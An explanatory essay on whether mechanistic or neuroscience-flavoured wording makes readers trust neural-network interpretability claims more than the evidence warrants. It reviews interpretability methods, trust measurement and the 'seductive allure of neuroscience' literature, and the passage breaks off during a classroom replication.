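# How technical explanation style affects trust in claims about neural network interpretability

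## What an interpretability claim says, and what it means to trust it too much

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Developers set up a training process instead of writing a network's behaviour by hand. The process produces a very large collection of numbers that nobody chose and nobody can simply read. An interpretability claim is a researcher's statement about what happens inside a network, such as "this component represents sentiment" or "this pathway produces refusals".

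Many interpretability claims use one of two technical vocabularies. Mechanistic style describes a finding as parts acting on other parts, with words like circuit, feature and pathway (the word "mechanistic" itself has several meanings in the field). Neuroscience style borrows words from brain science, such as neuron, region, firing and workspace. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have directly tested whether such wording makes a claim more convincing than its evidence warrants. Such a test would give people the same evidence about a network's internals in different words. The closest research is on explanations of human behaviour that include neuroscience, and on explanations of AI decisions. Before applying that research to interpretability, it helps to know what interpretability claims assert.

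### Inside a network

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, each layer adding its results to what it received from the previous one. The numbers at any point in this process are the network's internal activity, or activations. A unit that computes one of these numbers is called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain cell.

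Early researchers tried to interpret neurons one at a time. This went badly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Much of the field turned to directions instead. A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is a particular mix of those entries. Suppose the list is h = (3, 1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. The activity along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times v from h removes the direction and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The result has no activity along v, but both entries changed and neither became zero, so removing a direction is quite unlike cutting out a part.

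When a direction seems to correspond to something recognisable in the text, researchers call it a feature. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models. The simplest of their five methods took the difference between the average activity on positive words and the average on negative words. All five methods gave similar directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean the internal part (the direction) and sometimes what that part stands for (positive sentiment). Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of the term.

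A circuit is a set of parts that pass information to one another to carry out a task. Tigges and colleagues described one that the smallest GPT-2 model uses to complete stock sentences about a film. It consists of nine attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads read the adjective and the verb ("horrible", "hated") and write the sentiment to the later word "movie". Others read from all three words and write to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its completion.

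A direction that tracks sentiment may have no effect on the model's answers. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, trained a separate classifier on eight emotion directions in each of two small Qwen models, and it sorted tweets into positive and negative with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. This shows that the directions contain information about sentiment. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers make an intervention, which means they deliberately change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output. They can remove a direction (ablation), add more of it (steering), or swap in activity from a different input (patching).

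In the post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, describes asking the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found features for Dallas being in Texas, and then for the capital of Texas being Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the model used an intermediate step than a correct answer would be, since a model could have memorised the answer.

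### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

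Anthropic's post gives a milder example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers' analysis of its activity pointed to two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the last digit. Claude's account is plausible because people explain addition that way, but if the analysis is right, the account is not faithful to how Claude computed the sum.

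Claims about a model's internals can themselves be plausible and unfaithful. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more general problem with a common method, which interprets a component by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. People can find a convincing theme this way even for arbitrarily chosen directions in the model's activation space. In one study of BERT, an earlier language model, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. There is no agreed test that would settle such cases. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies with differing assumptions, which is why *Enhancing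 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the assessment of faithfulness as an open problem.

### Trust in the claim, the model and the organisation

Anthropic's post may lead a reader to trust Claude, Anthropic, or the claim about addition. These kinds of trust are easy to confuse, especially when a developer describes its own model, but one can rise while another falls. A reader who believes the finding about 36 + 59 has a reason to trust Claude's accounts of itself less, and might think better of Anthropic for publishing an unflattering result. That candour is evidence of the company's honesty, but an honest company can still misread a network. Similarly, a claim about which direction carries sentiment can be true even if the model judges sentiment poorly.

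Most of the theory of trust in this area concerns the AI model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines this trust as a belief that the model will keep to a specific "contract", held by a person who stands to lose something if it does not. The contract has to be explicit because a person can trust a model for one thing and not for another. The paper gives the example of a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that exposes the pattern lets users tell when to believe the output, so it raises trust for a good reason without changing the model's performance.

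Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) stresses that the two can differ, because a person's expertise and personality also influence how much they trust. People who trust a system more than it deserves misuse it by relying on it too much, while those who trust it too little neglect a system that could have helped them. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls trust that matches trustworthiness "calibrated", or warranted.

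We can make the same comparison for claims, using evidence in place of trustworthiness. Warranted trust in an interpretability claim is the degree of belief that the reported evidence supports. A reader who believes the claim more strongly than that trusts it too much, even if it later turns out to be true.

### One finding in three styles

In this invented example, a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with equal numbers of each, and gets 92% right. Accuracy falls to 61% when researchers remove one direction from the model's activity, but only to 91% when they remove a random direction instead. Bold type marks wording that goes beyond these results.

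In plain style:

> Removing one direction from the model's internal activity cut its accuracy at judging film reviews from 92% to 61%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 91%.

In mechanistic style:

> We have found **the sentiment feature**, which **drives** the **circuit** that the model **uses** to judge film reviews. Ablating it cut accuracy from 92% to 61%. Ablating a random direction left accuracy at 91%.

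In neuroscience style:

> The model has a **sentiment region** whose **neurons fire** when it **senses** praise or blame. **Lesioning** this **region** cut accuracy from 92% to 61%. **Lesioning** a random direction left accuracy at 91%.

| Marked words | What they add to the measurement |
|---|---|
| the | That there is only one. Accuracy of 61% is still above the 50% of guessing, so the model has something else to go on. |
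| sentiment, feature | That the direction stands for praise and blame. It might carry something else the task needs, such as the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". |
| drives, circuit | That connected parts pass information along a known route. Nobody traced any connections. |
| uses | That the model relies on the direction in ordinary operation. Removal may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary operation. |
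| region | That the function has a place. A direction mixes entries from across the whole list. |
| neurons, fire | That particular units become active on particular reviews. The researchers measured accuracy and nothing else. |
| senses | That the model perceives or feels something. |
| lesioning | That the researchers destroyed something at one site. Every unit goes on working after the removal. |

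"Ablating" is not marked as overstatement, because it is only the technical word for removing. Technical wording and overstatement are therefore separate. A writer can use a lot of jargon without claiming more than the data support, and can overstate badly in plain words, as in "the model decides by this direction alone."

Published studies with the same design give some idea of how much belief numbers like these deserve. Tigges and colleagues found that removing their sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews. The invented model loses 74%, or 31 of its 42 points above chance. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a single positive–negative direction from three newer models, and their accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points.

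Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on the unaltered activity and then applied to the altered activity. The drop therefore shows that this classifier could no longer find the sentiment, and is weaker evidence about the answers the model itself would have given. In places, Radwan's wording suggests much more, inviting readers to picture "surgically deleting the V-axis from its working memory" (the V-axis is the direction in question). Elsewhere in the paper, Radwan claims only that removing the direction degrades the readout, not that the direction is the unique cause of sentiment classification.

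The random control also deserves some suspicion. Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by their eight emotion directions, and accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger. Removing a random space of the same dimension lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But activity is spread unevenly across directions, and a random space contains very little of it. The emotion removal altered 4.66% and 8.10% of the activity (measured by its squared size), while the random removal altered 0.77% and 0.35%. When the researchers scaled the emotion removal down until both removals altered the activity equally, it lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random one. On film reviews the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some of this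 shrinkage is unavoidable, since a scaled-down removal leaves part of the emotion information in place. Still, these results make the 91% in the invented example less impressive. In a list of 2,048 entries, the length in the larger Qwen model, a random direction holds on average about one two-thousandth of the activity, so removing it would rarely hurt performance.

### Style effect and excess trust

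A style effect is the difference in readers' judgement between two texts that report the same evidence in different wording. If the mechanistic version also mentioned a further experiment, readers would have a good reason to believe it more, and the difference would no longer be an effect of style. Readers of every version must also judge the same statement, for instance that the direction affects how the model classifies film reviews, because otherwise one group might be rating a stronger claim than the other.

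A style effect alone does not show that readers trust a claim too much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that readers rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 and that the film-review evidence supports a rating of 60. One group rates the plain version 40 and the mechanistic version 58, a style effect of 18 points. These readers believed the plain version too little, perhaps because "one direction" sounded trivial to them, and the technical wording brought them almost to the right level. Another group rates the plain version 60 and the mechanistic version 78. The style effect is again 18 points, but the technical wording led these readers to believe the claim 18 points more than the evidence supports.

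Comparing the two texts gives the same result in both groups. Only the 60 distinguishes the groups, and it has to come from an assessment of the evidence that doesn't depend on how convinced the readers feel.

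## How an effect of wording on trust is measured

The readers in that example rated their belief in a claim. In many experiments on explanations, people rate something else, such as how good the explanation is or how well they feel they understand it. A change of wording could raise one of these ratings without changing another.

### Five outcomes

A satisfaction rating is a reader's own score for how good or satisfying an explanation is. It is easy to collect, but it measures the reader's opinion of the text, which can differ from her trust in the finding. For example, she may enjoy a clear explanation of a finding she doubts.

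Felt understanding is a reader's estimate of how well she understands something. The estimate may be wrong, and she may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people may say they understand a device's mechanism because they know how to operate it. The paper's main finding is that a mechanistic framing lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. If this also holds for interpretability claims, a mechanistic style could make readers believe a claim more while feeling that they understand it less.

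Stated belief is the measure closest to trust in the claim itself. The reader rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100. She loses nothing by answering carelessly, so researchers may want to pay her for accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that this requires a proper scoring rule, a formula under which nobody can expect to earn more by stating a belief other than their own. One common rule pays 1 − (s − p)², where p is the stated belief as a fraction and s is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reader who privately thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true can expect 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 if she says 60%, but only 0.72 if she says 80%. Researchers can calculate the payment only if they know whether the claim is true.

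Reliance is how often a person follows an AI system's output. Researchers can observe it directly, so they don't have to depend on answers people give without much thought. But it reflects trust in the model, not in a claim about the model. It is also hard to interpret without a record of when the output was right, since following good advice is sensible. The closest equivalent for a claim is a decision that depends on it, such as whether an engineer removes a "sentiment direction" to stop a product from judging its customers' moods.

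The ability to predict what the model will do with a new input is the hardest of these outcomes to inflate, because feeling sure doesn't make a prediction correct. But a person can predict well by noticing regularities in the model's behaviour, without any true beliefs about its internals. Some interpretability claims also make no difference to anything a user would see, so these predictions can't test whether a user understands them.

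### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they actually can, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated how well they understood mechanisms more than they overestimated their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion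 to properties of explanatory understanding that other forms of knowledge lack.

One suspected cause of the illusion is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they know how the whole thing works. This is a concern for mechanistic style, which names many parts. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, without measuring it, that belief in a source's authority could also enlarge the illusion. The size of the fall in ratings is also hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion too, so some of the fall may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

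Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who were reading explanations of AI decisions. Participants played lenders on a fictional website, where a model estimated the risk that each borrower would default. A table of 16 loan requests showed the estimates, with a borrower's details in red if they raised the risk and in blue if they lowered it. Having three or more dependents, for example, took 7 percentage points off one borrower's risk, counting from the average of 32%. (These amounts are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it.)

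Forty participants worked with a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online. After each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the borrower's details, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of particular values and how these interact.

| Stage just completed | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
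| Studying predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate for a borrower would fall in, and two asked which of three borrowers the model ranked most or least risky. Participants answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Between first seeing the explanations and the end of the study, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings. The moderated group lost confidence while writing. The online group, who spent much less time writing, stayed confident until they saw their results.

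A rating taken right after the explanations would therefore have overstated how much these people understood. The explanations may not have caused this, since the online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42. Nobody took the prediction test without seeing explanations, so we can't tell how much people learned from them.

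In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how well people felt they understood language models after using actual interpretability methods. Their browser tool lets non-experts try patching on large language models and read a model's intermediate activity as words (a technique called logit lens). Thirty-two people used it, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. The PatchLens group rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer test questions correctly (57% against 67%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that handling a model's internals inflates confidence. Within each group, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher on the test (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52).

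Another difficulty is that a questionnaire limited to how much people trust a technique can miss why they trust it, or that they have no settled view. When 13 philosophy graduate students at an earlier workshop by the same team were asked what they thought of interpretability techniques, several either declined to take a view or said that their trust in logit lens came from talking to the facilitators and not from its output.

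### Predicting what the model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested participants' predictions instead of asking for self-ratings. Participants saw five images with an image classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and went through this cycle three times. One group saw only the images and answers. Six other groups also saw heatmaps marking the parts of each image that mattered to the classifier, with a different heatmap method for each group. A control group saw heatmaps that were unrelated to the classifier and marked whatever was likely to catch the eye. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because they might have given away the answers. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from between 240 and 242 in each of three tasks.

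Colin and colleagues scored each method by its Utility, which is roughly the accuracy of the group that saw its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of the group that saw none. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. People without heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 62% of the time on average. People who saw the best method's heatmaps reached 82%, a Utility of 1.34, while the uninformative heatmaps scored 0.95. The second task used leaves from two plant families, and the best methods scored 1.13, compared with 1.02 for the uninformative ones. In the third task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed here because they show where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. For example, knowing that the ears matter doesn't help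 much when both foxes' ears look similar.

They also compared Utility with a standard automated measure of faithfulness, which blanks out the pixels an explanation marks as important and records how far the classifier's score drops. Methods with higher faithfulness did not tend to have higher Utility, and some of those that scored best on faithfulness were among the least useful to people. An experimenter therefore can't infer Utility from faithfulness, or the reverse.

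The uninformative heatmap is the part of this design most worth borrowing. It resembles a placebic explanation, a text that looks like an explanation but gives no information about the reasons for a decision. Without a group that sees one, researchers could mistake the effect of seeing an image for the effect of the information in it. The prediction test transfers less well to interpretability claims, because someone who has worked out that the classifier labels snowy images "wolf" can predict its output without knowing which of its components respond to snow.

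### Explanations as aids to a decision

Guo and colleagues evaluate an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The experimenter must first specify what the decision-maker doesn't know, what she can do, what each outcome is worth, and how likely each possibility was beforehand. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

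The framework then separates three quantities. The theoretic value is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information about the case, compared with knowing only how common the disease is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people miss when they decide unaided. The behavioural value is how much people actually improve when they get the explanation.

They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because the explanation contains no further information. It can only help people who would otherwise struggle to use the information. The same reasoning applies to style. If two texts report the same evidence and have the same implications, an ideal reader ends up with the same belief after reading either one, so any effect of style comes from the limitations of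 real readers. The effect might still be good, for instance if technical terms help specialists take in the evidence. A study could test this by measuring whether the specialists' decisions get better or worse, but not by asking how much they liked the text.

The researchers applied the framework to earlier experiments with people. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive hotel reviews by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the various explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

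The interpretability example is an alignment audit that checks whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, and briefly described the most important features for each input. The five explanation types differed only in how many features they showed. Showing one or two features had no effect on accuracy (0.00), while showing three, four and five raised it by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. The theoretic value levelled off after three features but remained well above these gains, which suggests that the judge left much of the available information unused.

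However, the researchers had a language model, Qwen3-14B, simulate the human decisions, and the same model had written the feature descriptions. Only the prompt with features told the model to act as a security analyst, so the comparison mixes the effect of the features with an effect of wording. The audit is a useful demonstration of the calculation, but it is not evidence about human auditors.

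### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested yet how wording affects trust in interpretability claims, and little research comes close. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other kinds of explanation.

The experiment would need four versions of each claim, combining strong or weak evidence with plain or technical wording. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) used a similar design, presenting good and circular explanations of behaviour with and without irrelevant neuroscience. For the film-review claim, the weak version might report only that accuracy fell when researchers removed the direction. The strong version could add a random control that changed the activity by the same amount, and report the same result in several models. Each reader would see one version, chosen at random, and rate how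 likely it is that the direction affects the model's judgements.

Comparing trust in published papers would not isolate the effect of wording, because bold wording sometimes comes with good evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a paper that claimed to be "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm inside a model. The paper's methods alone would not justify that phrase, but several groups independently replicated the findings. Readers who trusted that paper more than a modestly worded one could have been responding to its evidence.

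All four versions should be about the same length, since readers may take length as a sign of quality. Interpretability researchers should then compare the plain and technical versions and list anything that one implies and the other doesn't. In the film-review example, "ablating" would pass this check and the words in bold would fail. A technical version that passes may be rather mild. Experimenters could add one with stronger wording, but that would test overstatement, since "circuit", taken literally, adds a claim.

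Using claims that other researchers have since confirmed or overturned would help, because the outcomes would determine what a scoring rule should pay and give some idea of how much trust was warranted. A single outcome is weak evidence of warranted trust, since a well-supported claim can fail and a poorly supported one can turn out to be right. But if about 60% of the claims with a certain kind of evidence held up, 60 is a reasonable rating for a new claim of that kind. Finding enough of these claims could be difficult, and experts would recognise the famous ones.

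### A worked example

Suppose that the experiment gives these average ratings of belief (the figures are invented):

| | Plain wording | Technical wording | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Strong evidence | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Gap between strong and weak | 30 | 22 | |

Technical wording raised belief whether the evidence was strong or weak, but by three times as much when it was weak. The gap in belief between strong and weak evidence fell from 30 points to 22, so readers of the technical versions responded less to the quality of the evidence.

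The strong claim's rating rose less, and this doesn't seem to be only because a rating of 70 has less room to rise. The difference remains if we convert the ratings to odds. Going from 40% to 52% multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.6, while going from 70% to 74% multiplies them by about 1.2. This comparison is crude, because it treats a group's average as one person's belief. A yes-or-no question would have distorted the result much more. If people accept a claim whenever they think it more likely than not, the average reader's answer would change for the weak claim but not for the strong one.

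The ratings alone, including the narrower gap between them, can't show whether the technical wording did any harm. If 55% of the weakly supported claims and 75% of the strongly supported ones held up, the correct gap would be 20 points, and readers of the technical versions would be closer to it.

The narrowing, an 8-point difference between the two style effects, would also be much harder to detect than the 12-point effect. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and each person read one text, an experiment would need about 70 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the 8-point difference, it would need about 300 per version, or 1,200 people in all. A study with 61 participants, like PatchLens, could not reliably detect either.

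## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations of behaviour

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues found that non-experts are more satisfied with an explanation of human behaviour when it mentions the brain, even if the mention explains nothing. Psychologists now call this the seductive allure effect, and have argued about how large it is, what causes it and whether pictures of brains also produce it. None of the dozens of experiments on the effect have been about neural networks.

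### The original experiment

Participants read about a finding from psychology and then an explanation of it. One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when the correct figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people "have trouble switching their point of view" and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation, that people "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", only restated the finding.

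The neuroscience versions of both explanations included a claim, attributed to brain scans, that the curse "happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" involved in self-knowledge. This identifies where something happens in the brain, but doesn't explain why people misjudge each other. Experts thought such additions made the good explanations worse.

The 81 novices rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3. They all saw both good and circular explanations, but one group saw only versions with neuroscience and the other only versions without it. On average, they rated the good explanations 0.88 and the circular ones −0.28. Neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations by about one point and had little or no effect on the good ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, the circular explanations must have averaged roughly −0.8 without neuroscience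 and 0.2 with it. Novices who saw neuroscience still preferred the good explanations, but by less than half as much as those who didn't.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. The students also rated circular explanations higher when they included neuroscience. The experts rated circular explanations about the same with or without neuroscience, and found good explanations less satisfying when they included it. Expertise may not be the reason for this difference. As the blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out in Discover, the experts were older (27 on average, against 20 for the other two groups), and the groups may also have differed in education, interests and values.

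The added sentence reports a finding from brain scans, which a reader could reasonably take as further evidence that the curse of knowledge is real. The seductive allure effect is therefore not quite a style effect, because the sentence adds information as well as changing the wording.

### Do brain images persuade?

Many people who cite the seductive allure effect have pictures in mind, but the 2008 experiment on that effect used none. The claim about pictures comes from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008). Across three experiments, readers rated the scientific reasoning in articles about brain research higher when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph, a map of activity across the scalp or no image.

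Some of these comparisons were not entirely fair. One fictional article argued that watching television could improve mathematical skill, because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. The bar graph showed only the total activity in the lobe, while the brain image also showed that the active areas had similar shapes and positions. This similarity is relevant to the argument, so readers had a good reason to be more impressed by the image.

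The third experiment avoided this problem by comparing an image with no image. Participants read a BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans and rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. Agreement was 0.26 points higher when a brain image appeared beside the article.

Michael, Newman and colleagues had trouble reproducing this result in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They ran the experiment ten times, online and on paper, with 1,971 people in all. Across these runs, the image changed agreement by between −0.06 and 0.32 points. When they combined their data with the original results, the estimate was 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Even the upper end is about half the original effect. Hook and Farah ran three further experiments with 988 people and found that brain images made no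 difference to how readers judged the quality of the reasoning.

Michael and colleagues also repeated the experiment with circular explanations, in five online studies with 797 people, to check whether people had become more sceptical about neuroscience since 2008. Neuroscience text raised satisfaction in all five studies, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Combined with the original result, the estimate was 0.40 points (0.23 to 0.57). The effect of the text therefore persisted, but at half its original size or less.

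They suspect that the images had little effect because the BBC article was already about neuroscience. Both groups had read about brain scans, so any persuasion may have happened before they looked at the picture. To someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes are, a picture of them may also be no more helpful than an ink blot. Hook, quoted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, draws a similar distinction for court cases, where jurors may find neuroscientific testimony more convincing than other testimony, but brain images on their own add little.

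### Length, jargon and the mention of a brain

Neuroskeptic also objected that the neuroscience made the explanations in the original experiment longer. It gave readers two apparent explanations, one psychological and one neurological, instead of one. Either difference could have impressed readers even if the added text had not been about the brain.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this by varying the length of explanations and their neuroscience content separately. They added superfluous psychology to the plain explanations to make a long version, and shortened the neuroscience explanations to make a short one. The participants, 322 according to the abstract but 381 according to the method section, were a mixture of undergraduates and paid online workers. Each person rated four explanations from −3 to +3.

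| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.58 |
| Circular explanations | −0.13 |
| With neuroscience | 0.34 |
| Without neuroscience | 0.11 |
| Long | 0.34 |
| Short | 0.12 |

Length and neuroscience each independently added a little over 0.2 points. Neuroskeptic was therefore right that longer explanations seem better, but length doesn't account for the effect of neuroscience. Both effects were much smaller than the difference between a good explanation and a circular one.

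The neuroscience effect also depended on the finding being explained. It was small for the "attentional blink", a brief lapse in attention after noticing something. All the neuroscience in that explanation was in a separate sentence, and the researchers suggest that this made its irrelevance easier to see. The effect tended to be stronger where the neuroscience was part of the causal explanation, as in "the parietal lobe governed the babies' expectations". Technical terms in interpretability claims are usually part of the causal explanation too, as in "the sentiment feature drives the circuit".

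In a second study (255 people according to the abstract, 260 according to the method section), participants saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or said they were equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of cases when neither explanation included neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. So people could still tell the explanations apart when both included neuroscience.

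The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others recognised that the neuroscience was irrelevant, and one objected that naming frontal lobe areas "just states where the processing is occurring". The researchers suspect that studying psychology at an introductory level may make the effect worse. In the 2008 experiment, too, the neuroscience students were more attracted to the irrelevant neuroscience than the novices, who were introductory psychology students.

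The third study (159 or 170 people) is the most relevant to interpretability, because it varied how technical the wording was. One group read explanations that mentioned the brain in simple terms, such as "brain scans" and "visual area". Another read explanations that used as much specific jargon as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both groups gave an average rating of 0.29, compared with −0.03 from people who read explanations without neuroscience.

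This comparison between simple and technical terms comes much closer to measuring the effect of style than the original experiment did, since both versions report brain activity found by scans. It found no effect of jargon, but each group had only about 85 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, which is about the size of the neuroscience effect in the first study. The comparison with the group without neuroscience is even weaker, because Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins took that group's ratings from their first study instead of assigning people to it at random, and they excluded inattentive participants only from the new groups.

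If merely mentioning the brain is enough to make an explanation of behaviour more convincing, that may be because it makes the explanation seem more fundamental or more scientific, among other possibilities. An interpretability claim is already about the inside of the system, however it is worded. Replacing "direction" with "region" wouldn't add a lower level of explanation, so it might have a smaller effect than adding neuroscience to a psychological explanation.

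### Sixty experiments together

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, none of them experts. On average, explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.25 standard deviations of individual ratings higher than those without it (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). With a difference of this size, the average reader of the neuroscience version gives a higher rating than about 60% of the people who read the other version.

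The results behind that average vary widely. A new experiment of this kind would probably produce a result between −0.22 and 0.72 (the prediction interval). About 87% of the variation between results (a share called I²) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Removing eight outliers lowered the average effect to 0.20 and I² to 43.5%, and narrowed the prediction interval to between 0.00 and 0.40.

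The true average may be lower. Small experiments with no effect were suspiciously rare, which suggests that some researchers never published theirs. Only one of the four unpublished studies that the reviewers found reported a significant effect. The reviewers also used only the strongest result when an experiment had several neuroscience conditions. But they averaged good and circular explanations together, which would dilute an effect that mostly concerns circular ones. They found no clear sign that the effect has faded as the public has grown used to neuroscience. The estimated decline of about 0.01 standard deviations a year was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

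Much of the variation comes from how researchers ran the experiments. Text had larger effects than images, perhaps because most image experiments added a picture to an article that already described brain research. Combining images with text did not reliably produce a larger effect than images alone.

Effects were also larger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each person saw only one kind (0.18). Someone who has just read a plain explanation can notice what it lacks when the next one mentions the brain. In a study by Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), people who saw a brain image after another version rated it half a standard deviation higher, while those who saw it first gave it no advantage (−0.02). According to a commentary published by the radio station KNKX (2013), images may persuade when something draws attention to them and people have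 no better way to judge the research.

Most people who read about a finding in the news see only one version, so 0.18 is probably the more realistic figure for them. Someone who reads a developer's dramatic announcement alongside a cautious academic paper can compare two versions, and may find the paper disappointing.

### A replication in a classroom and online

For years, a lecturer at the University of Göttingen has used the curse of knowledge to warn biology and biochemistry students about empty explanations. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings given by 887 students between 2008 and 2022. Each student received one of the four versions of the explanation on a slip of paper and rated it from −2 to +2.

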